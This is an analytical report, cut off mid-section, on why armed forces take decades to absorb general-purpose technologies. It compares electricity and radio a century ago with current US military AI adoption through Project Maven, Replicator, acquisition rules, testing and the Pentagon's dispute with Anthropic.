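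American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Many simply replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later came "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so that a department could shut down when it had no work. This typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product:

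saving in total cost = fuel's share of cost × share of fuel saved

Even at the top of both ranges, the saving is 0.03 × 0.25, or three-quarters of one percent.

The large gain came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, move them when the work changed, and run cranes through the space that the shafts had filled. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarized reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Firms that had just paid for electric drive may have exaggerated the gain, but even a tenth of it would have exceeded the typical fuel saving.

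Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow start largely to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Electricity from central power stations also became much cheaper after about 1914. In the 1920s firms built new plants in which each machine had its own motor (unit drive). Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5 percent a year in that decade, after three decades of growth below 1 percent a year.

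Changes in the labor market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. The forty-year wait was therefore partly an accident of American economic history, and another general-purpose technology need not repeat it.

### Electricity in armies and navies

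Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio. On the dreadnought battleships, electric range finders and communications let a central director control all the heavy guns together, which made accurate long-range fire possible. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German vessels at sea. Commentators had expected electric weapons instead. One magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up an enemy's ammunition from afar. Experts' predictions were not much better. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

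The indirect effect is real but hard to measure. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the Second World War, American industry built over 250,000 planes, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electric power made such mass production possible, but so did the moving assembly line and government money, and Ding and Dafoe do not separate the effects of the three.

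For the delay, Ding and Dafoe traced two electrical innovations, each through an early adopter and a late one.

| Use | First military version | First use in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain, a "patchy" network) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, badly | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric gun firing in navies | Early 1870s (Britain) | First World War | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
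| Electrically powered army guns | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s |

The last row is weak evidence, since it concerns the minigun, a very fast-firing weapon that no army was trying to adopt in 1914. The length of the delay also depends heavily on the starting date. Absorption time starts from a usable technology, so the British navy took about 14 years to get its patchy radio network, counting from the first shipboard sets in 1900. Counting from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888 would make the delay 26 years.

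Militaries were short of people who understood electricity. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Fiske complained that most of the Navy's best electrical men, including officers, had left for companies and colleges. He proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but nobody formed one until the war with Spain in 1898, when a vice president of General Electric raised about a thousand volunteers. Leading militaries still relied on volunteer technical reserves in the First World War. Britain did not create a dedicated corps to maintain its army's electrical and mechanical equipment until 1942, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 members.

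Until 1898, the US Army wired its coastal forts for direct current, while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running separate power systems became expensive, and the Army eventually had to adopt the commercial standard.

### Why the US Navy was slow to use radio

The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, and for the second half of that time it owned the equipment without yet using it effectively. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, records that every surface vessel had radio by the middle of 1907, but that its use in running the fleet did not grow quickly.

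Ding and Dafoe, drawing on the historian Susan Douglas, blame senior officers for the US Navy's slow adoption of radio. A captain at sea had been master of his ship because nobody on land could reach him. With radio, an admiral or an official in Washington could give him orders in mid-voyage and question him about any he had not carried out. Captains saw this as a threat to their authority, and they could resist it because each controlled how his ship used its radio. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Woodrow Wilson to overcome their resistance.

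Captains also had practical reasons to doubt radio. In a 1911 fleet exercise, according to the Naval Submarine League, only three of seven submarines attacked their assigned battleships, because the others never received the radio order to attack. An officer who preferred not to depend on radio may have distrusted the equipment rather than wanted to protect his status, and a century later it is hard to tell the two motives apart.

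When the Navy did use radio, it fitted the technology to its existing habits. Howeth writes that until the end of the First World War, the service treated radio largely as an extension of the telegraph cable and a way to communicate with and between ships. Mill owners did much the same when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the overhead drive shafts.

### Britain, Russia and the submarine

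Ding and Dafoe's main claim about who gains, the industrial dependency hypothesis, is that a general-purpose technology favors militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Most uses of electricity were civilian, so most of the engineers, suppliers and standards were too. Financial intensity and organizational capital may determine whether a force adopts a particular electrical device, but the civilian base affects every device.

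They test the hypothesis on Britain and Russia. Russia was a first-rank power before 1914, but its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Its military tried hard to compensate by training scientists, subsidizing companies and testing equipment, and it did well in some specialties. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 Russian forces jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat.

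None of this electrified the Russian forces as a whole. Russia imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and when war stopped the imports, its own factories could not make them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians were also poorly equipped to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which could recruit from a large electrical industry, had effective military radio and signals intelligence in the same war.

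Russia was poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been more conservative, so electrical industry might have had little to do with the gap. Submarines serve as the control case because they were also new and disruptive and entered service in the same years, but had few uses outside war and so were not a general-purpose technology. If poverty or conservatism explained Russia's failure with electricity, Russia should have lagged as badly in submarines.

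Russia fielded capable submarines in the First World War despite its weak shipbuilding. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, the best of which matched foreign classes, and had launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels during the war, and one class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. A small body of specialists could run a submarine force, whereas an electrified army needed trained people almost everywhere.

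The comparison between Russia's submarines and its defeat at Tannenberg is clever, but it has several problems. Submarines ran partly on electricity, and Russia depended on Germany for their more powerful engines. The army failed at Tannenberg, while the navy operated the submarines and may have been the better organization. But the navy had its own trouble with radio, having relied on German sets in the war with Japan. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they have only one case.

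The Russian record best supports the claim that a weak civilian base can hold back even an eager military. A strong base may still not be enough for fast adoption, since the US Navy took fifteen years to absorb radio even though the country had a large electrical industry.

### Whether the gap narrows

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow the gaps between countries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that these technologies spread quickly because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low. Horowitz thought in 2018 that AI might narrow military gaps in this way if armies could use algorithms close to commercial ones. The defense analyst Paul Scharre (2026) makes a stronger claim, that drones and AI are already ending the technological dominance the United States had with stealth and precision weapons. He calls the conflict with Iran the country's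 first experience of this.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adoption. By Ding and Dafoe's standard, an army that buys one dynamo has not electrified, and a militia with AI-guided drones has adopted only one use of AI, much as the Russian navy mastered the electric mine. The militia could close the gap in that use while falling further behind in intelligence, logistics and arms production. This may matter little to the weaker states Scharre discusses. If a state only needs to make the losses from attacking it too high, a few good uses could be enough, and its enemy's advantage in many other uses would not help much.

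The United States and China both have large AI industries, so the hypothesis's prediction for them depends on how well each military is connected to its own country's industry. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a Chinese system that moves commercial techniques into military use through procurement. It cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 Chinese military contract notices for AI from 2023 and 2024, which found state-owned firms at the center and a growing number of nontraditional suppliers. A working paper by Ding compares how much each country's defense and commercial sectors share research, know-how, facilities and investment, and finds China well behind. These findings could both be correct, because the contract count measures activity rather than sharing. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed that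 American links are not secure either.

### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Ding later applied the argument to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he contends that spreading a general-purpose technology widely matters more to a country's rise than inventing it first. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, recounts his example of Japan. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of programmers and computer scientists. Ding and Dafoe calculate that from 2000 to 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

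Ding therefore gives more weight to a broad base of competent engineers than to a few brilliant researchers. In a 2023 article he argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", because it was better at producing new technology than at getting it into general use. That judgment may be out of date. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard draws the opposite lesson from Beijing for businesses, citing an April 2026 working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, *China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy*.

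If Ding is right, a seven-month civilian lead in the best models is a poor guide to national power. But a technology can spread well through a country's economy without spreading well through its armed forces. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies could make the breakthroughs while budgeting and bureaucracy slow the government down, and that China could reach them later but adopt them faster.

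### Where AI differs from electricity

Ding and Dafoe suggest that the full military effects of AI might not arrive until around the 2050s. They count forward from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s by roughly forty years, the time between the first practical electrical machinery and the American productivity surge. They also mention evidence that this delay has become shorter with each new general-purpose technology. Their estimate depends on how closely AI resembles electricity, and the two differ in ways that affect some causes of the delay much more than others.

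The biggest difference from electricity is that AI software can be copied. Factory owners kept steam because a new plant was expensive and the old one still ran, but an armed force can put a new model on computers it already has. It can also rent computing power by the hour, roughly as factories could buy cheap electricity once utilities began selling it. This should shorten the delay for software by years. It helps less with drones and ships, which still have to be built or refitted, and computing itself needs chips and power stations. An essay published by the Modern War Institute in March 2026 puts China's installed generating capacity at more than double America's.

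A general model also needs fewer supporting inventions than electricity did. Engineers had to devise the searchlight, the range finder and the radio set separately, each with its own parts and training. One language model can translate an intercepted message, summarize a report and write code, and users give it each new task in ordinary words. For desk work, this shortens the long wait for supporting inventions, which is central to Ding and Dafoe's explanation.

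AI can also reduce the skill its users need, whereas a writer in *Nature* in 1877 thought electricity would require every ambitious soldier to become something of an electrician. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, but that with AI steering the last stretch, the hit rate exceeds 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. These figures come from operators and manufacturers, who have seen the systems at work but also have reason to praise them. Even if pilots need less skill, engineers still have to adapt the software to each weapon and fix it when the enemy changes its jamming, and militaries have to compete for those engineers with companies that pay well.

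Data and networks will not get much cheaper because models do. Daniels noted that militaries often lack clean and comprehensive data to train AI. A navy could copy a maintenance model to every ship in a day, but if each ship records its repairs differently, the model will have little usable data until people agree on a format and correct the old records. Ships and brigades also need secure connections that survive jamming. Fixing the data and building these connections will take people and time, as rewiring the forts did, unless AI can do the work itself.

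The comparison with electricity seems strongest on trust and authority. Of the US Navy's fifteen years with radio, about eight passed before every surface ship had a set, and about seven passed afterward. If the Navy could have copied radios like software and equipped the whole fleet in 1899, it would have avoided the eight-year wait for equipment. But captains would still have objected to taking orders from shore, and the sets would have been even less reliable than they were in 1907. The remaining delay would probably have been at least seven years, because crews would also have lacked the experience they gained while the equipment was spreading.

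## Buying, testing and approving military AI

In the US armed forces today, officials can stop an AI system at five stages before it reaches its users: the requirement, the budget, the contract, testing, and the security approval known as an authority to operate. Radio, by comparison, met resistance from captains once it was already aboard their ships. Steckler notes that each cost overrun or failed program has encouraged new rules. Much of the delay therefore comes from rules meant to fix earlier problems, and removing a rule may bring its problem back.

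### Who can stop a project, and why

Until 2025, a service that wanted a major new system submitted its requirement to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), where senior officers from all the services reviewed it. They could send it back if the system duplicated another project or would not work with the other services' equipment. The Pentagon has since abolished JCIDS, which leaves the services freer to approve their own requirements.

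The services next need a budget, which they start drafting about two years before the money arrives, and Congress can cut or redirect any part of it. This gives elected representatives control over what the military buys, but it suits predictable purchases better than experiments. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that a House subcommittee demanded a line-by-line account of the money he wanted for experiments. Congress can also keep old equipment in service. For more than a decade the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one that copes better with jamming, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly refused.

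Programs must lock in long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, according to Legis1's summary of work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. This gives officials a reason to sign large contracts quickly, before someone moves the money elsewhere.

Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer must determine that the competition was fair and the price reasonable. A losing company can file a protest, which may delay the work for months. These rules are meant to prevent favoritism and overcharging, and the Pentagon has found faster ways to meet them. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September that flexible agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything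 app* (2026). On one marketplace, a company can satisfy the competition rule with a five-minute video.

Federal law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions to determine whether typical military users could fight with them. Each service has its own testers. For major programs, the Pentagon's operational test office also approves the test plans and reports the results to Congress. A bad report can delay the decision to begin full production, but it does not automatically cancel the weapon. Steckler cites RAND figures showing that testing and evaluation account for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons.

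Software also needs an authority to operate. The official responsible for the network's security can refuse it if leaks or intrusions seem likely. Stanley called this approval one of the bottlenecks that are "really really hard to get around". He said that going from an open call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", not counting the time spent on the requirement and the budget. If choosing a vendor now takes days, nearly all of the 18 months must come after that choice.

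### How long major weapons take

The average major program takes just over 12 years from its start to its first usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Of the 75 major programs, 43 had delivered that capability, after an average of 11 years. Another 17 had not yet delivered and expected to need about 12.4 years. GAO expects the 12-year average to rise because it leaves out six programs that have no new delivery date.

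These 12 years don't measure absorption time. They include the years spent designing and building the systems, most of which are ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites. GAO also stops counting when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. By this report's definitions, those units have fielded it, but they may not yet fight any better.

Some of the delay is clearly institutional, though. GAO found that programs fix their requirements years in advance and then work through a rigid sequence of stages, whereas leading companies release a basic version and improve it with customers' help. Projects that don't involve building an aircraft or ship can take this long too. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that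 the program was not incorporating user feedback and that its list of unaddressed problems was growing.

### Project Maven, from 2017 to the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 with a Pentagon team of about 45 people. The team wanted software to search drone video for possible targets, because drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google, an early supplier, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor.

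The best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that combines video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents. An analyst can select a target that AI has marked, compare the forces able to strike it, and order the strike from the same screen. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq invasion. Exercises are easier than wars, which probably made the software look better, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in staff.

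Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. By early March 2026, about 16 months later, American forces were using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Maven itself had taken about nine years to reach a war on that scale. Claude got there faster because it was added to a system that already had users, data and secure networks. Much of the time militaries take to absorb AI seems to go into building the first system and getting it accepted, and later additions can benefit from that work.

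The most quoted figures about Maven come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Katrina Manson interviewed for her book *Project Maven*. The official said that the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, and that computer vision raised the number to 1,000 and Claude to 5,000.

Stanley said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. That is an average of about 340 a day, although they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. At the official's figure of 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed all 13,000 in under three days. If that figure is right, the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets probably set the pace of most of the campaign, and faster software would have added little. Stanley also said the war had shown a need to plan operations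 around the munitions expected to be available over 90 days.

These figures also do not measure accuracy. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes critics who blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. The reported cause does not show whether Maven was at fault, since people working without AI have also relied on old records by mistake. But a staff that handles ten times as many targets has less time to notice that a record is old.

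Peak daily use of Maven's language models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that such models process), rose by 4,425 percent during the air war. Stanley said his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but that the Pentagon's computing capacity might not keep up. A shortage of computing hardware can therefore become the main delay for software already in service.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven to become a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the budget, only on March 9, after the war had started. In his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, he gave stable funding as a reason. Aaj TV reported in *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026) that the change was due to take effect by the end of September. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, so an AI system can spread widely without this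 status. But a program that depends on temporary support is easier to cancel, and Maven survived partly because successive offices kept paying for it.

### Replicator, LUCAS and the MQ-8C

The Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to field thousands of attritable drones (cheap enough to lose) within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

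Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, had tried to save time by using the services' existing money instead of asking for a separate budget line. But because the money was theirs, the services insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slower and used up the time saved on the budget. A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two separate offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition.

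Replicator is weaker evidence about whether institutions or hardware set the delay. Steckler also blames the depleted American industrial base, which struggles to get drone parts from outside China. If factories could not have built thousands of drones by August 2025, Replicator would have missed its target even with perfect contracting, though it would have chosen better drones.

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, went much faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 through a program for fielding new technology faster. Less than a year later, LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran. Engineers had copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone, so nobody had to spend years deciding what the weapon should do or whether the idea worked. It is not yet known how many LUCAS drones the company could build.

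The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter for surveillance and targeting, started almost as quickly. The Navy received an urgent request in 2011 and signed a $262 million contract in 2012, and the helicopter first flew a year later. Development, operational assessments and safety checks took six more years, and the Navy cleared the helicopter for operations in 2019. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft.

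The hardware could fly in 2013, so factories were not the main reason for the wait. But engineers kept changing the helicopter while others tested it, and Steckler does not separate the two kinds of work. The MQ-8C also had a harder job than LUCAS, because it has to return and land safely near people repeatedly, while LUCAS, an attack drone modeled on the Shahed, makes a single flight.

| Case | From | To | Time |
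|---|---|---|---|
| Major programs that have delivered | Program start | First usable capability | 11 years on average |
| Maven | Founding, 2017 | War with Iran, 2026 | About 9 years |
| MQ-8C | Urgent request, 2011 | Clearance for operations, 2019 | About 8 years |
| Replicator | Launch, 2023 | Hundreds of drones, August 2025 | About 2 years |
| New software | Open call for proposals | Authority to operate | Up to 18 months |
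| Claude in Maven | Partnership, November 2024 | War with Iran, March 2026 | About 16 months |
| LUCAS | Contract, summer 2025 | Combat, 2026 | Under a year |

The rows start and finish at different points, so they do not form a ranking. The three shortest times all start after someone had settled the requirement and found the money. They suggest the United States can move in about a year when the system is simple or fits into something it already has.

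### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon ended JCIDS and replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related capabilities. One such executive could have managed both halves of the Switchblade. Congress put parts of two reform bills into the defense authorization act for 2026. The AI strategy of January 2026 then created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that are not written into law.

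Steckler sees a drawback in each change. JCIDS was slow, but companies and buyers learned from it what the military needed. A portfolio executive takes on specialized work that several teams used to share, and the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Central control also doesn't guarantee speed. One office has managed the F-35 fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, and the program still had more than a decade of delays.

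The January strategy also set the 30-day target for adopting new models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that it left the method to later guidance. The target is hard to reconcile with an 18-month route to an authority to operate, which would make a model a year and a half old when it entered service. Officials could do both by approving a platform once and then running a much shorter check on each new model inside it. Maven and the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, are the obvious places to try this.

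GenAI.mil gives staff access to Google's Gemini and, more recently, to tools from OpenAI and xAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. Rogelberg (2026) calculates in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the June figure is about 43 percent of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people. Adoption-capacity theory predicts such rapid growth for office software that costs little and leaves everyone's job intact.

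User counts show that a tool has been fielded, but they are little evidence of how much the work has improved. Michael said that a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Both men were promoting the program, and Rogelberg notes that the quality of the output is still in doubt.

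The strategy's more directly military projects have shown less progress. The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that it had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The delay matters because these projects were supposed to show whether the reforms worked beyond office work, although a few months is minor by the standards of weapons buying.

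In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Pentagon was carrying out its responsible AI policy, which is supposed to speed adoption by making systems trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. By then, the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during this gap the Air Force had trouble getting information about other organizations' practices while it built its own oversight system. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing problem.

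An understaffed oversight office could delay projects that need its approval, or let projects proceed unchecked if they don't need it. GAO's survey of ten Pentagon organizations, each about one AI project, suggests that projects are proceeding unchecked. Four organizations said that no requirements for their project matched the responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects cannot represent all 378, but they give no sign that ethics reviews are holding back military AI.

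It is too early to judge the reforms by how long weapons take to deliver. Nearly all the programs in GAO's 12-year average began under the old rules, so the average would stay high for years even if every new program moved quickly.

### When the supplier sets terms

Maven's language model came from a single company, Anthropic, so a disagreement with that company became a problem for the military. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Talks between the two later broke down over those limits, which the Pentagon wanted to replace with permission for "any lawful use".

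The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not be able to rule out a military use that the law allows. Under its January strategy, the department is to use models free from such limits, and commanders have an obvious interest in not discovering conditions on their software during a war. Anthropic was defending restrictions that the Pentagon had already accepted, and it was unwilling to leave the limits to the law alone. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, wording that Steckler calls deliberately loose.

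The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic's lawsuit over the label had brought mixed results by mid-2026.

On May 1, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorized on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, to avoid depending on one supplier again. But authorizing a vendor is only the first step in replacing Claude. Michael said he could not simply switch on a few other models, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. As of mid-2026, it was unclear which models would replace Claude in Maven.

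The dispute could therefore add to absorption time even though Claude was already in service, because staff must connect, test and approve a replacement. The length of the delay is unknown. Having eight vendors should make the next dispute less disruptive if the Pentagon connects more than one of them before it needs a replacement. The new suppliers may bring difficulties too, since both OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations after signing contracts without the limits Anthropic wanted.

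Contracts can settle some of these questions in advance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

### The case for speed and the case for testing

Stanley argues that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action." Fielding a weapon late can also lead to deaths. Ukraine, whose approvals are far quicker than American ones, has shown that some of the testing of cheap drones can happen in the field. If a $500 drone fails, its users can stop buying it. Testing every such drone the way fighter jets are tested would take longer than the enemy needs to make it obsolete.

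In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational test office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Two former directors of testing warned that the cuts could leave the military with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The cuts may not save time, because the law still requires the tests, and Steckler observes that the number of human evaluators limits how quickly the military can validate an autonomous system.

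Many rushed systems support the warning. The military fielded the M-16 rifle in a hurry, and it often jammed for marines in Vietnam. The Army issued untested body armor in the early 2000s. Switchblade drones reached the field relatively quickly, but limited early testing had not prepared them for Russian jamming in Ukraine.

Rushing a program can also delay it. Work on THAAD, a missile defense system, began under a 1992 contract, and testing started in 1995. After years of failed tests, the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system entered service in 2008, 16 years after the contract. Haste may explain only part of that time, because hitting a missile with another missile is difficult at any pace.

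GAO has found a similar problem in the Pentagon's fast route for finishing prototypes or first deliveries within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 relied on immature technology. Eight of those 18 were still on the route at the latest count, and seven had not yet matured their technology. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years, but it was a new version of an aircraft that had flown for decades and would have been easier on any route. The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers, begun in 2018, had still not delivered a usable capability by June 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

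A rough rule can show when testing saves time. A test is worth its delay if

chance of catching a serious fault × delay the fault would cause later > length of the test

Suppose a trial takes six months, and a fault it missed would later ground the system for 24 months. The trial saves time on average if it has more than a 25 percent chance of catching such a fault (0.25 × 24 = 6). If engineers could fix the fault in two weeks with a software update, a six-month trial could never save time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same testing rule can be sensible for a missile defense system and wasteful for a small drone. The calculation leaves out the people a fault might kill, and preventing those deaths can justify a test even if it delays the system.

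Language models fit neither case neatly. They are easy to update, which favors short trials, but each update can change how they behave on thousands of tasks, so earlier trial results may no longer hold. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the military can no longer test a system once and deploy it indefinitely. They want more evaluators, test facilities and legal staff, and note that the Pentagon did not add any of these in proportion when it went from one frontier vendor to eight. A presidential memorandum in June called for both rapid deployment and reliable AI but did not name an office responsible for reliability or provide money for it.

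Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will also work around a model they do not trust. The Pentagon could then meet its 30-day target for every new model without its units fighting any better.

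## Doctrine, careers and resistance inside the services

A system can pass its trials, receive security approval and reach a unit, then stay in storage because soldiers may not have the training to operate it or their commander may not trust it. Sometimes the service has not worked out how units should use it, as with Replicator, which came with no new doctrine. These problems can take years to fix even when there is almost nothing to build. Steckler points out that the US Army started developing a new fitness test in 2013 and adopted the final version in June 2025. That took 12 years, about as long as the average major weapon takes.

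Changing how a brigade fights is harder. Scholars disagree about what drives such change, and they have four main explanations: worried politicians, senior officers, the assumptions that officers share, or troops in the field.

### Worried politicians and German tanks

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that armed forces rarely change their doctrine on their own initiative, because a new doctrine makes planning less certain and devalues skills that officers have spent their careers acquiring. Politicians leave the services alone in quiet times, but when a foreign threat grows, they look more closely at the war plans and press for better ones. They get help from officers Posen calls mavericks, who have unconventional ideas and are willing to work with civilians. In one of his cases, British air defense, ministers made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters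 in the late 1930s, although its leaders preferred bombers, and the fighters won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

German tanks are a harder case for him. Adolf Hitler paid for rearmament and liked tanks, and Heinz Guderian, a signals officer who moved to tanks, fits the role of the maverick. But German soldiers had done much of the thinking before Hitler took power in January 1933. Modern War Institute's *The Future of Drones in the US Army* recounts how General Hans von Seeckt assigned 400 officers, a tenth of the officer corps, to 57 committees to study the First World War. The resulting 1921 manual stressed movement, initiative by junior leaders and cooperation between arms. After exercises in 1931 and 1932, General Oswald Lutz proposed making the infantry faster instead of slowing the tanks to walking pace. A new manual in 1933 directed the other arms to fit in with the tanks, though the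 army had no tanks in Germany at the time.

Soldiers therefore came up with most of the ideas, while Hitler provided the money and pushed for speed. Civilian pressure seems to explain how quickly an army expands its use of a new method better than where the method comes from.

The Germans wrote doctrine and held exercises with stand-in vehicles while they were still developing and building tanks. They formed three panzer (tank) divisions in October 1935 and had four and a half years to improve them before attacking France on May 10, 1940. During that time they invaded Poland, then reviewed their performance and found faults in supply, doctrine and training. France formed its first two heavy armored divisions on January 16, 1940, and a third on March 20, which left the first two 115 days to prepare and the third 51. France had more tanks than Germany, and some of them were better, so tank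 production did not set the delay.

### Shared assumptions in the French army

Fear of Germany was at least as strong in France, so something else must explain why the French army changed so late. In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier attributes the delay to culture, meaning the assumptions officers share about what soldiers can do and how wars go. In her account, politicians set the conditions an army works under, often for domestic reasons, and culture determines which responses its officers can imagine.

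In 1928 France cut conscripts' service to one year, largely because the political left distrusted a long-serving professional army. French officers assumed that men with a year's training could not carry out fast, improvised attacks. They relied on "methodical battle", in which headquarters controlled every step and the whole force advanced at the pace of infantry supported by artillery. French manuals from 1921 to 1936 described the tank mainly as support for infantry. Even the motorized division France created in 1933 to scout ahead had to match the speed of the infantry it screened.

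A theory based on culture can become circular if the only evidence for a rigid culture is that the army lost. In this case, a foreign attaché could have seen some evidence in the 1920s, before the defeat. The French War College concentrated on France's successful campaigns of 1918, while Seeckt asked his committees which problems of the war still had no solution.

### Careers for naval aviators

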